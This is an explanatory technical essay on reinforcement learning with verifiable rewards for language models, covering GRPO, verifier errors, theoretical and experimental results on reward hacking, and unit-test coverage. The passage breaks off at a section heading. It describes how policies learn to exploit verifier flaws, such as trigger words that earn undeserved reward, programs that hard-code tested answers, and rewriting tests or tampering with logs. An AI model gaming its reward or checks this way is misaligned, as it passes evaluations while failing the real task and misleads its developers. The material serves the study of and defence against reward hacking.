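# When a reward signal can be trusted for open-ended exploration in reinforcement learning

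## Rewards, verifiers and exploration in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error: the system acts, its results are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies that build large language models use it after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus. The score, or reward, stands in for what the designers want, such as a correct answer or a working program, but it rarely matches that goal perfectly. If the reward is too generous, training reinforces behaviour that scores well but fails the task. How freely a model can safely search for reward therefore depends on how good the reward is, and in which respects.

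The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for producing responses or actions. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task. The verifier is the program, proof checker or model that assigns a reward to each rollout. The intended reward is the reward a perfect judge of the designers' goal would give, but in practice no such judge is available during training.

### One step of training

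Training starts with a prompt, such as a competition mathematics problem. The policy generates several answers, with some randomness so that they differ. The verifier scores each answer, in the simplest case 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the higher-scoring answers more probable, and the cycle repeats with new prompts.

A reward of this kind is one number for a whole rollout and carries no advice on how to improve it. The direction of learning comes from comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares the rollouts for one prompt with each other. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model. Each rollout *i* in a group receives an advantage:

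A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage raises the rollout's probability and a negative one lowers it. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second model, often as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

Suppose only one rollout in a group of eight is correct, but the verifier accepts both that rollout and a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

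| Rollout | Reward given | Advantage | Intended reward | Advantage with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +2.65 |
| The wrong one that passes | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Each of the other six | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.38 |

The update treats the two accepted rollouts identically. Accepting the wrong one reinforces wrong behaviour and also reduces the correct one's credit by about a third. If the group had contained no correct answer, the wrong rollout would have been the only one accepted and would have received +2.65. On hard tasks, where correct attempts are rare, a wrongly accepted rollout can therefore get the strongest reinforcement.

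If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that such groups are common even with a correct verifier. It also concludes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, because the idealised analysis showing that GRPO raises the success rate holds for any yes-or-no reward.

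GRPO restrains changes to the policy in two ways. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing a rollout's probability. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, discourages drift away from a reference policy, usually an earlier copy of the model. Neither restraint depends on whether a rollout is right. In training R1-Zero, the version of R1 that learned by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient at 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the policy changed more than how far it moved overall. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* explains that the policy may move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances room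 to explore against stability.

### What makes exploration open-ended

The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a set of example answers. These may contain mistakes, but someone can read them before training starts, and they stay the same as the model changes. In online reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training examples, and each update changes what it will generate next. A verifier that scored every early rollout correctly may later have to score kinds of rollouts that its designers never considered.

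Open-ended exploration means training of this sort, in which the policy generates its own attempts and may find behaviour that no one demonstrated or foresaw. Length matters a great deal. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens (words or fragments of words) long, and later up to 65,536. DeepSeek deliberately skipped supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesised that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

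A model can develop new habits late in training. The DeepSeek-R1 supplement tracks words that signal second thoughts, such as "mistake" and "retry", and reports that their number grew five- to sevenfold over training. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The pretraining data contained plenty of worked reasoning that the habit could draw on, but a reviewer who read rollouts at step 3,000 would have had little reason to predict it. This habit was useful, but a way of fooling the verifier could emerge just as late.

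Tools widen the search again because a policy that can run commands and edit files can change more than the text it gives the verifier. It can change its surroundings, possibly including the files that the verifier reads. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes rewritten tests and tampering with logs or software interfaces separately, as "environment-level" exploitation. R1 had no access to search engines or calculators, so its training record provides little evidence about that class.

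### Kinds of verifier

The simplest check is answer matching, in which a program extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a stored one, perhaps after standardizing the notation. For code, the verifier runs unit tests, which execute the submitted program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. All three checks apply written rules. R1's reasoning rewards came from answer matching and unit tests, plus a format reward for placing the reasoning between the right markers.

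A learned reward model is a neural network that predicts a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. DeepSeek instead trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs judged by another of its models, DeepSeek-V3. The judge saw each pair four times, with the two responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear margin between them. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers.

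Model judges are language models that grade a response directly, often against a rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that a grader can check separately. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, a model judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the rubric reward is the weighted average of these scores after they are rescaled to between 0 and 1. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also allows negative weights for things a response should avoid, and notes that a rubric with a single yes-or-no criterion of correctness reduces to the ordinary verifiable reward. A rubric therefore differs from an answer key mostly in who decides whether a criterion is met and how much room that decision leaves for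 error.

Scoring each criterion separately is appealing partly because it gives partial credit. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the strongest model met every criterion on only 40.4% of a benchmark's tasks, and five models did so on fewer than 5%. With an all-or-nothing reward, a weak policy on tasks like these would mostly produce groups of rollouts that all score zero, which give GRPO no learning signal. A fractional score keeps the rollouts distinguishable, but it also rewards responses that meet the easy criteria and miss the hard one.

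### False positives, false negatives and reward hacking

A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, such as a program that handles the tested inputs and fails on others. A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects. If the answer key holds "1/2" and the checker only compares strings, "0.5" is a false negative. Gupta and Joshi measure the two separately, as the share of wrong responses that earn a reward and the share of correct responses that do not. Both definitions depend on what the designers count as correct. A correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive only if they also want valid reasoning.

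False negatives and false positives do different kinds of damage. A false negative lowers a good rollout's probability whenever other rollouts in its group score higher. A false positive raises a bad rollout's probability, so later groups contain more rollouts like it, which can be wrongly rewarded in turn. This cycle requires the policy to be able to reproduce whatever triggered the error, which distinguishes an exploitable error from a random one.

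Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that fails the intended task. Wang and colleagues write the intended reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* as r\*(x, y) and the reward used in training as r̃(x, y). They define hacking as occurring when optimisation systematically shifts probability towards responses that maximise r̃ while r\* gets worse. A single response that passes by luck doesn't count, because the definition concerns the direction in which training moves the policy. The model doesn't need to intend to cheat, since the advantage formula is enough to produce this shift.

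### How trusted rewards became the rule

The practice of reserving long online training for rewards that fixed rules compute owes much to two projects. The first was Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*. They kept the RLHF objective, including its KL penalty, but replaced the learned reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. They trained with PPO on 29,946 prompts. About half were mathematics problems with known answers, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program could check.

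They also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward on a grade-school mathematics benchmark. This was noisier and did worse than the verifiable reward alone. The gains from RLVR were still modest. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on that benchmark, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

In the same experiments, Lambert and colleagues found that when they loosened the KL penalty, the models moved further from their starting point and their average score across all evaluations usually fell. They call this overoptimisation. It can happen even when the verifier makes no mistakes, because a reward for correct arithmetic does not measure anything else the designers wanted to keep.

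Guo and colleagues used rule-based rewards to train DeepSeek-R1 on reasoning tasks. They used no neural reward models on these tasks, whether to score final answers or individual steps, because they had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the whole process. Helpfulness and harmlessness have no answer key, so the last stage of R1's training did use learned reward models. That stage ran for 1,700 steps, but the team used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because they found that more steps with them "may lead to reward hacking".

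The evidence for that limit is a graph in the DeepSeek-R1 supplement. Over a run of about 700 steps, the score from the helpfulness model rises while performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, declines. The builders of this reward model had taken care over order and length, so the graph is decent evidence that ordinary care in building a reward model does not prevent hacking. But it shows only one run, so it doesn't establish that 400 steps would be safe for another reward model, or that 700 would be too many.

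The late stage raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general responses, from 62.1 for the last intermediate model to 87.6 for the final R1. A language model grades that test too, so some of the gain could reflect a bias that the two graders share.

Retellings have tended to make the lesson more absolute. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, a set of course notes, describes mathematics and code as giving unambiguous rewards that avoid the reward hacking problems of RLHF. Guo and colleagues claim only that, as training goes on, a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit than one assigned by predefined rules. That claim does not establish how many wrong answers a particular set of rules accepts.

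### The spread to rubrics and agents

Researchers have since trained models on tasks well beyond mathematics and code. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rubric rewards in medicine, science and instruction following, but warns that they remain proxies, because training teaches the policy to pass the rubric as the training-time judge applies it. *DEEPRUBRIC* trains research agents through GRPO, using a judge's scores and smaller rewards for format, citations and tool use. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* reports substantial gains from expert-written rubrics on both agent tasks and instruction following.

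DeepSeek's model card for its V4 series describes separate specialist models, trained with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO and then merged into one. Fireworks AI's *what deepseek v4 says about training platforms*, a vendor's commentary, reports that for tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek has dropped conventional reward models and uses the policy itself as the judge, training its judgement alongside its writing. DeepSeek had earlier limited model-based rewards to 400 steps, so the change suggests that developers find such rewards useful, but it is little evidence of how often they are wrong.

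Research on verifier errors still covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no study up to September 2026 of how verifier errors affect training on agent tasks. The evidence on agent tasks comes from audits of the graders.

Whether a reward can support open-ended exploration depends on several properties. The reward should have few exploitable errors. Its checks should reject a large share of the relevant wrong behaviours (coverage) and accept only behaviour that meets the stated specification (soundness). That specification must capture what the designers intended (validity). The policy must be unable to alter, read or replace the system that computes its reward (tamper resistance), and the verifier should remain reliable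 when someone deliberately searches for its weaknesses (resistance to attack).

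## Which verifier errors a policy can learn to exploit

The first property on that list, having few exploitable errors, depends on the policy as well as the verifier, because a policy can exploit an error only if it can reproduce what triggers it. A verifier that is good enough for one model may therefore not be good enough for another, or for the same model after more training.

### Why no imperfect reward is safe for every policy

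Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved a theorem about what a reward can guarantee when nothing limits the policy. They compare two reward functions, for instance the training reward and the intended one. Write V₁(π) and V₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

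V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

Policy π′ is then better than π under the first reward but worse under the second. If the two rewards never rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders, the pair of rewards is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it. That reward becomes hackable if the robot can also clean a room with some probability. A policy that always cleans the attic, and cleans the bedroom 60% of the time, earns an average reward of 1.6 and cleans 1.6 rooms on average. The reward ranks this policy above one that always cleans the attic and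 kitchen, and cleans the bedroom half the time, which earns 1.5 but cleans 2.5 rooms.

The theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Over the set of all stochastic policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, a training reward is hackable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the intended reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. When neither exception holds, some small change in those frequencies raises one expected reward and lowers the other.

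A policy can learn to exploit a verifier that accepts just one wrong answer. Suppose a policy gives the right answer half the time and otherwise gives a wrong answer that the verifier rejects, so its average reward is 0.5. If it shifts to giving the right answer 40% of the time and the accepted wrong answer 60% of the time, its average reward rises to 1 even though it is right less often.

Restricting the set of policies helps only if the restriction is severe. Skalse and colleagues tried excluding policies with low reward, and then policies that behave too randomly. The theorem still applied both times because the remaining sets allowed small changes in every direction. For any intended reward and any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, however, there is an unhackable reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the intended one. This does not show that a particular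 verifier is unhackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) obtains an unhackable pair relative to a set of just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. The result does not cover anything the policy might do in between.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard clearly too restrictive and argues that a definition of hacking should set a threshold for the true reward instead. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking, since training may never reach the policies on which the two rewards disagree. In practice, they recommend limiting either the policies or the optimisation. The risk from a verifier with known flaws therefore depends on which policies training is likely to reach.

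### Random errors

Suppose first that the verifier's mistakes depend on nothing except whether a response is correct. Let *a* be the false-positive rate and *b* the false-negative rate, and let the intended reward r\* be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong response earns *a* on average and a correct one earns 1 − *b*. One formula covers both:

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × r\*

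GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant *a*. What remains is the intended comparison between rollouts, multiplied by

J = 1 − a − b

This quantity is Youden's index, J, the share of correct responses the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and a coin toss has J = 0. If J is negative, the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong response than a correct one. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, J is 0.7, so the average update points in the right direction but is weaker than it would be with a perfect verifier.

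GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which noise also changes. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected gap between the advantages of correct and wrong responses is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Random noise shrinks this gap most on hard prompts. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, the verifier in the example leaves about 70% of the gap that a perfect verifier would give. On a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time, it leaves only 36%, because false positives make up most of the rewards and inflate σ.

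In the simplest version of their model, the probability *x* of a wrong response changes at the rate

dx/dt = −η × (J/σ) × x²(1 − x)²

where η is the learning rate. Only J can change the sign. If it is positive, wrong responses die out; if it is zero, nothing moves on average; if it is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. They flipped the verdicts of a set of unit tests at chosen rates and averaged five runs for each setting. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

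| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The sign of J determines the direction of learning, and a slightly negative J destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with positive J changes the rate of learning and not its "fate". Their experiment supports the claim about rate better than the claim about fate, because all the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and the authors take no position on where those runs would have ended. Their analysis also shows that with a KL penalty towards a fixed reference, training settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J, so more training may not close the gap.

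The two runs with J = 0.3 also differ. At a success rate of 12.8%, the J/σ formula gives an advantage gap of about 1.6 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.7 when all are false positives, which matches the order of the results. But the formula assumes large groups, and with eight rollouts per group, most groups in the false-negative run would have contained no reward at first.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found still less harm in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each, and inverted all the test outcomes for randomly chosen groups of rollouts. Late validation scores stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean run's 0.890 at every noise rate they tried up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and at 20% noise the 95% interval runs from a loss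 of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so these figures do not establish a safe level of noise.

Inverting a whole group turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − 2p)A, and 1 − 2p equals J when the two error rates are equal. Flipping rollouts one at a time does more damage because it scrambles the ranking within a group. At a 10% rate, the best score was 0.864 with separate flips, 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.900 without noise, although only two runs support the first figure. Real errors cluster to some extent. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between an answer checker's failures across eight rollouts for the same prompt, though the prompt's difficulty may explain part of it.

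In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for a fixed share of math questions. By Gupta and Joshi's account, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems, when rewards were flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, there was no learning. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4. J therefore gives the average direction of learning, but not how much noise a particular model can tolerate.

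Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time a prompt came up, so no feature of a response could predict an undeserved reward. They state that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. They also replaced the unit tests with a language-model judge that predicted whether each test would pass, which makes errors depend on the program. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. These were single runs, and the two judges differed in accuracy as well as in the pattern of their mistakes, but the second curve looks like reward hacking, unlike any of the random-noise curves.

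### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion than Plesner or Lv and their colleagues, using a different kind of error. They replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The trained model was also less likely than the untrained one to produce at least one right answer in several attempts.

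On a question with a wrong key, the verifier always rejects the right answer, so *b* is 1 and J equals −*a*, where *a* is the share of wrong responses that match the key. Training pushes the policy in the wrong direction each time the question appears, so the error never averages out. Zhu and Kang used mistakes that the model already tended to make, so *a* was not negligible. This consistent push explains why wrong keys can do damage that random flips do not. But the rewarded answer differs from question to question, so the policy cannot learn a single behaviour that also earns reward on new questions. Accuracy should therefore fall gradually. The effect of wrong programs that pass weak tests can also be limited. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), they inflated training reward without changing held-out accuracy.

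Training on wrong answer keys seems to hurt performance, but how much is less certain. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used the model's most common wrong answer in 96 attempts as the wrong key. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost every key was wrong. Llama models earned high training rewards but generalised poorly, which suggests that they had memorised the wrong answers.

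Some of Qwen's resilience may come from having memorized benchmark problems. According to figures cited by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random ones and collapsed quickly with inverted ones. A stable score on an old benchmark is thus weak evidence that bad rewards were harmless.

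### Errors that the policy can trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a general behaviour triggers a verifier error. It calls an error random if it is independent of the prompt and response once correctness is known, and systematic if it depends on them. The rate of a random error stays fixed during training, but the rate of a systematic error can change because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid it.

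Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can always compute the correct answer. Training ran for 500 steps, each with 64 new questions and four rollouts per question. They set the difficulty so that both models started at a reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 with a perfect verifier. They then added one flaw at a time to the verifier and tested the trained models on 500 new questions.

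| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B correct | OLMo3-7B correct | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
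| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

"Delay" means that the true success rate lags behind the clean run but ends near it, though OLMo's 80.0% fits this definition only loosely. In a plateau, the true success rate stops improving too early, and in a collapse it falls.

Learning plateaued when the verifier accepted near misses because its false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then earned the same reward, so the advantages vanished and learning stopped. The two trigger words had different effects because training reinforced a whole way of answering along with each word. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of a mostly sound calculation. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output,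 which did not give them a way to do the arithmetic. In one example, the model answered −33.0534 when the correct answer was 79.637.

False negatives were far less harmful, even when they were very common. In one test the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first was almost every answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive words. Both then improved at the arithmetic. A verifier that makes only false negatives can still reinforce an unwanted habit, but it rewards only correct answers, so the policy still has to get the arithmetic right.

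To explain which triggers do harm, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*:

C(t) = average of A\*(y) over the rollouts y that contain t

Here A\* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give. C(t) is positive if rollouts containing the trigger are usually better than the others in their group, and negative if they are usually worse. The second factor is how often the untrained policy produces the trigger. The experiment used 51 three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate model trained on each. Each phrase occurred in 5% to 15% of 9,216 responses sampled from the OLMo model. Four of these phrases show the pattern.

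| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 | Uses the phrase in correct sums |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 | Uses the phrase in correct sums |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeats the prompt and never answers |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Drops the phrase and solves the sums |

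The last two phrases have nearly the same conditional advantage, but the more common one destroyed the model, while the other disappeared as the model learned the task. An audit that recorded only the verifier's average error rate would not show this difference. It would also be misleading for another of the paper's tests, in which the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. That verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the two-sided version, yet training went worse, apparently because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

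The most direct evidence that exploitability depends on the policy comes from a third model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. With the "python" flaw, it learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier because it never produced the word. But it did worse than the base models under other flaws. With the "Certainly" flaw, it plateaued much lower, and when the verifier accepted near misses, it collapsed at most tolerances, probably because it was already good at getting close to the correct answer.

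The main results held across three random seeds and on a model with 32 billion parameters, but they come from one arithmetic task with flaws the researchers designed. Even the "rare" phrases occurred in about one response in twenty, so the experiments provide little evidence about triggers that a policy produces once in a thousand attempts, which are the ones a reviewer is most likely to miss.

### How fast a rare trigger can spread

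Suppose a trigger appears in 0.1% of rollouts and always earns the reward, while other rollouts earn it 30% of the time. The trigger's advantage in expected reward is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Let *s* be the share of rollouts that contain the trigger, and suppose each training step adds 0.1 times this advantage, or 0.07, to the log-odds ln(s/(1 − s)). The log-odds start at ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ −6.91 and reach zero after 6.91/0.07 ≈ 99 steps, when half of rollouts contain the trigger.

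The exploit is hard to notice for the first half of that time. At step 50, the trigger appears in about 3% of rollouts, and the average reward has risen from 0.30 to 0.32. By step 99, the average reward is 0.65. If the triggered rollouts are all wrong and the other rewards are correct, the true success rate has by then fallen from 30% to 15%.

By the same arithmetic, a trigger that appears in one rollout in a million would need only twice as long, 198 steps. But the policy has to produce the trigger before training can reinforce it. With 512 rollouts per step, as in R1-Zero's training, the 0.1% trigger would appear about every second step. The one-in-a-million trigger would take, on average, nearly 2,000 steps to appear. A short run would probably never produce it, but R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would include it about five times.

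The figure of 99 steps depends on several simplifications. The growth rate of 0.1 is arbitrary, and the calculation ignores clipping, division by the standard deviation, sampling noise and any penalty for leaving a reference policy. It also assumes that log-odds grow at a constant rate for a constant advantage. Rad and colleagues derive that behaviour for updates that penalise KL divergence from the previous policy. For the plain policy gradient, they obtain an additional factor, here s(1 − s), which is tiny while the trigger is rare. With that factor, the 0.1% trigger takes about 14,500 steps to reach half of all rollouts. Neural networks share parameters between responses and may not follow either formula, so the true time could differ greatly from both estimates.

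The most important assumption is that the other rollouts stay at 30%. Correct and triggered rollouts earn the same reward, but triggered ones overtake correct ones in the example because repeating a phrase is easier than solving a hard problem. If the policy could learn both equally easily, both kinds of rollout would grow at the same relative rate under the constant-rate formula, and correct rollouts would still outnumber triggered ones 300 to 1.

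Results from Egashira and colleagues are consistent with this. The policy could learn to do their sums, so honest answers eventually earned about 0.9. When the trigger "python" earned an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, it badly delayed training but no longer caused a full collapse. In the Qwen run, the true reward fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. When the trigger worked half the time, the policy stopped using it and learned almost normally. The same flaw would presumably be more dangerous on tasks where honest success stays rare. Some flaws also take much longer to exploit than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that planted eight biases in a model judge. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

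### When accepted errors displace correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the competition between correct answers and accepted errors directly. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response, and they treat training as smooth, exact ascent on the average reward. Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and let *q* be the hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is then p(1 − q). With a dot for a rate of change, their Proposition 3.1 is that reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if, at some moment,

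p × q̇ > (1 − q) × ṗ

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses overall. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and rising by 0.02 per unit of time, while *q* is 0.1 and rising by 0.05. The loss is 0.025 and the gain is 0.018, so correctness falls at a rate of 0.007 while reward rises. If *q* rose by only 0.03, the loss would be 0.015 and correctness would rise, even though errors would make up a growing share of accepted responses.

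Proposition 3.2 gives the condition for the hacked share to grow in the first place. Sort responses into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N), each with some positive probability. For each group, let *s* with the group's letter be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make that group more likely. The hacked share grows if and only if

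(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. The second term, hack bias, is never negative and grows in proportion to *q*, because errors that are already common contribute more to the update. The share grows whenever leakage is positive, however small *q* is. If leakage is negative, the share shrinks unless *q* is large enough for hack bias to outweigh the leakage.

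The smallest case has one prompt and three responses, one of each kind, each with its own parameter. Leakage is then −1 and the squared distance is 2, so the hacked share grows only if *q* exceeds one half. A policy that starts with mostly correct answers therefore unlearns the hacked response, even though the verifier never penalises it. A trigger that works on every prompt could still spread in such a policy, because each success with it updates the same parameters, while correct answers to different prompts may have little in common.

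The condition holds only for the current parameters, and all its terms change during training. It is still a reason to measure *q* on the policy's own rollouts before training begins, as well as the verifier's error rate on a fixed set of examples. Measuring *q* requires an independent check of correctness, because the training record looks the same whether or not it contains accepted errors, as Moya and colleagues also prove.

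## Test coverage: wrong programs that pass

An independent check of correctness is hard to get for programming tasks, because unit tests pass any wrong program that gives the right outputs on the tested inputs.

### What coverage means for a reward

The coverage of a reward is the share of relevant wrong behaviours that its checks would reject. With unit tests, the relevant behaviours are the wrong programs the policy might write. If we weight each program by how often the current policy writes it, coverage equals 1 − *a*, where *a* is the false-positive rate. Training changes these weights, so the same tests can have high coverage at step 1 and low coverage at step 1,000.

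Software engineers usually use "coverage" to mean how much of a program's code runs during the tests. Line coverage is the share of its lines that run, and branch coverage is the share of its branches, such as the two outcomes of an "if". Neither measures whether a test would notice a wrong result. Mutation testing comes closer to the meaning needed here. It makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small deliberate fault, and the mutation score is the share of these "mutants" that fail at least one test. Coverage of the task distribution is a separate matter of whether the training tasks span the work that the designers care about. For example, perfect tests on sorting problems give no assurance about database code.

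Take a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The reference solution is one line, in which % gives the remainder after division:

year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

Three tests expect False for 2023 and True for 2024 and 2000. Any one of them runs the only line, so line coverage is 100%. The line has three comparisons and two logical operators, and reversing any one of these five gives a mutant that fails at least one test. The mutation score for this set of mutants is therefore 100% too. Two wrong programs still pass:

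| Program | 2023 | 2024 | 2000 | 1900 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | False | True | True | False | True |
| year % 4 == 0 | False | True | True | **True** | True |
| year in (2024, 2000) | False | True | True | False | **False** |

The first wrong program contains an ordinary mistake, and the second just lists the tested answers. The first would fail a fourth test on 1900, but the second would pass it. Testing many random years would soon catch the second program, which is wrong for about a quarter of all years. But the first is wrong for only three years in every 400, so a test of a hundred random years would miss its mistake 47% of the time.

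### How well the cheaper measures predict coverage

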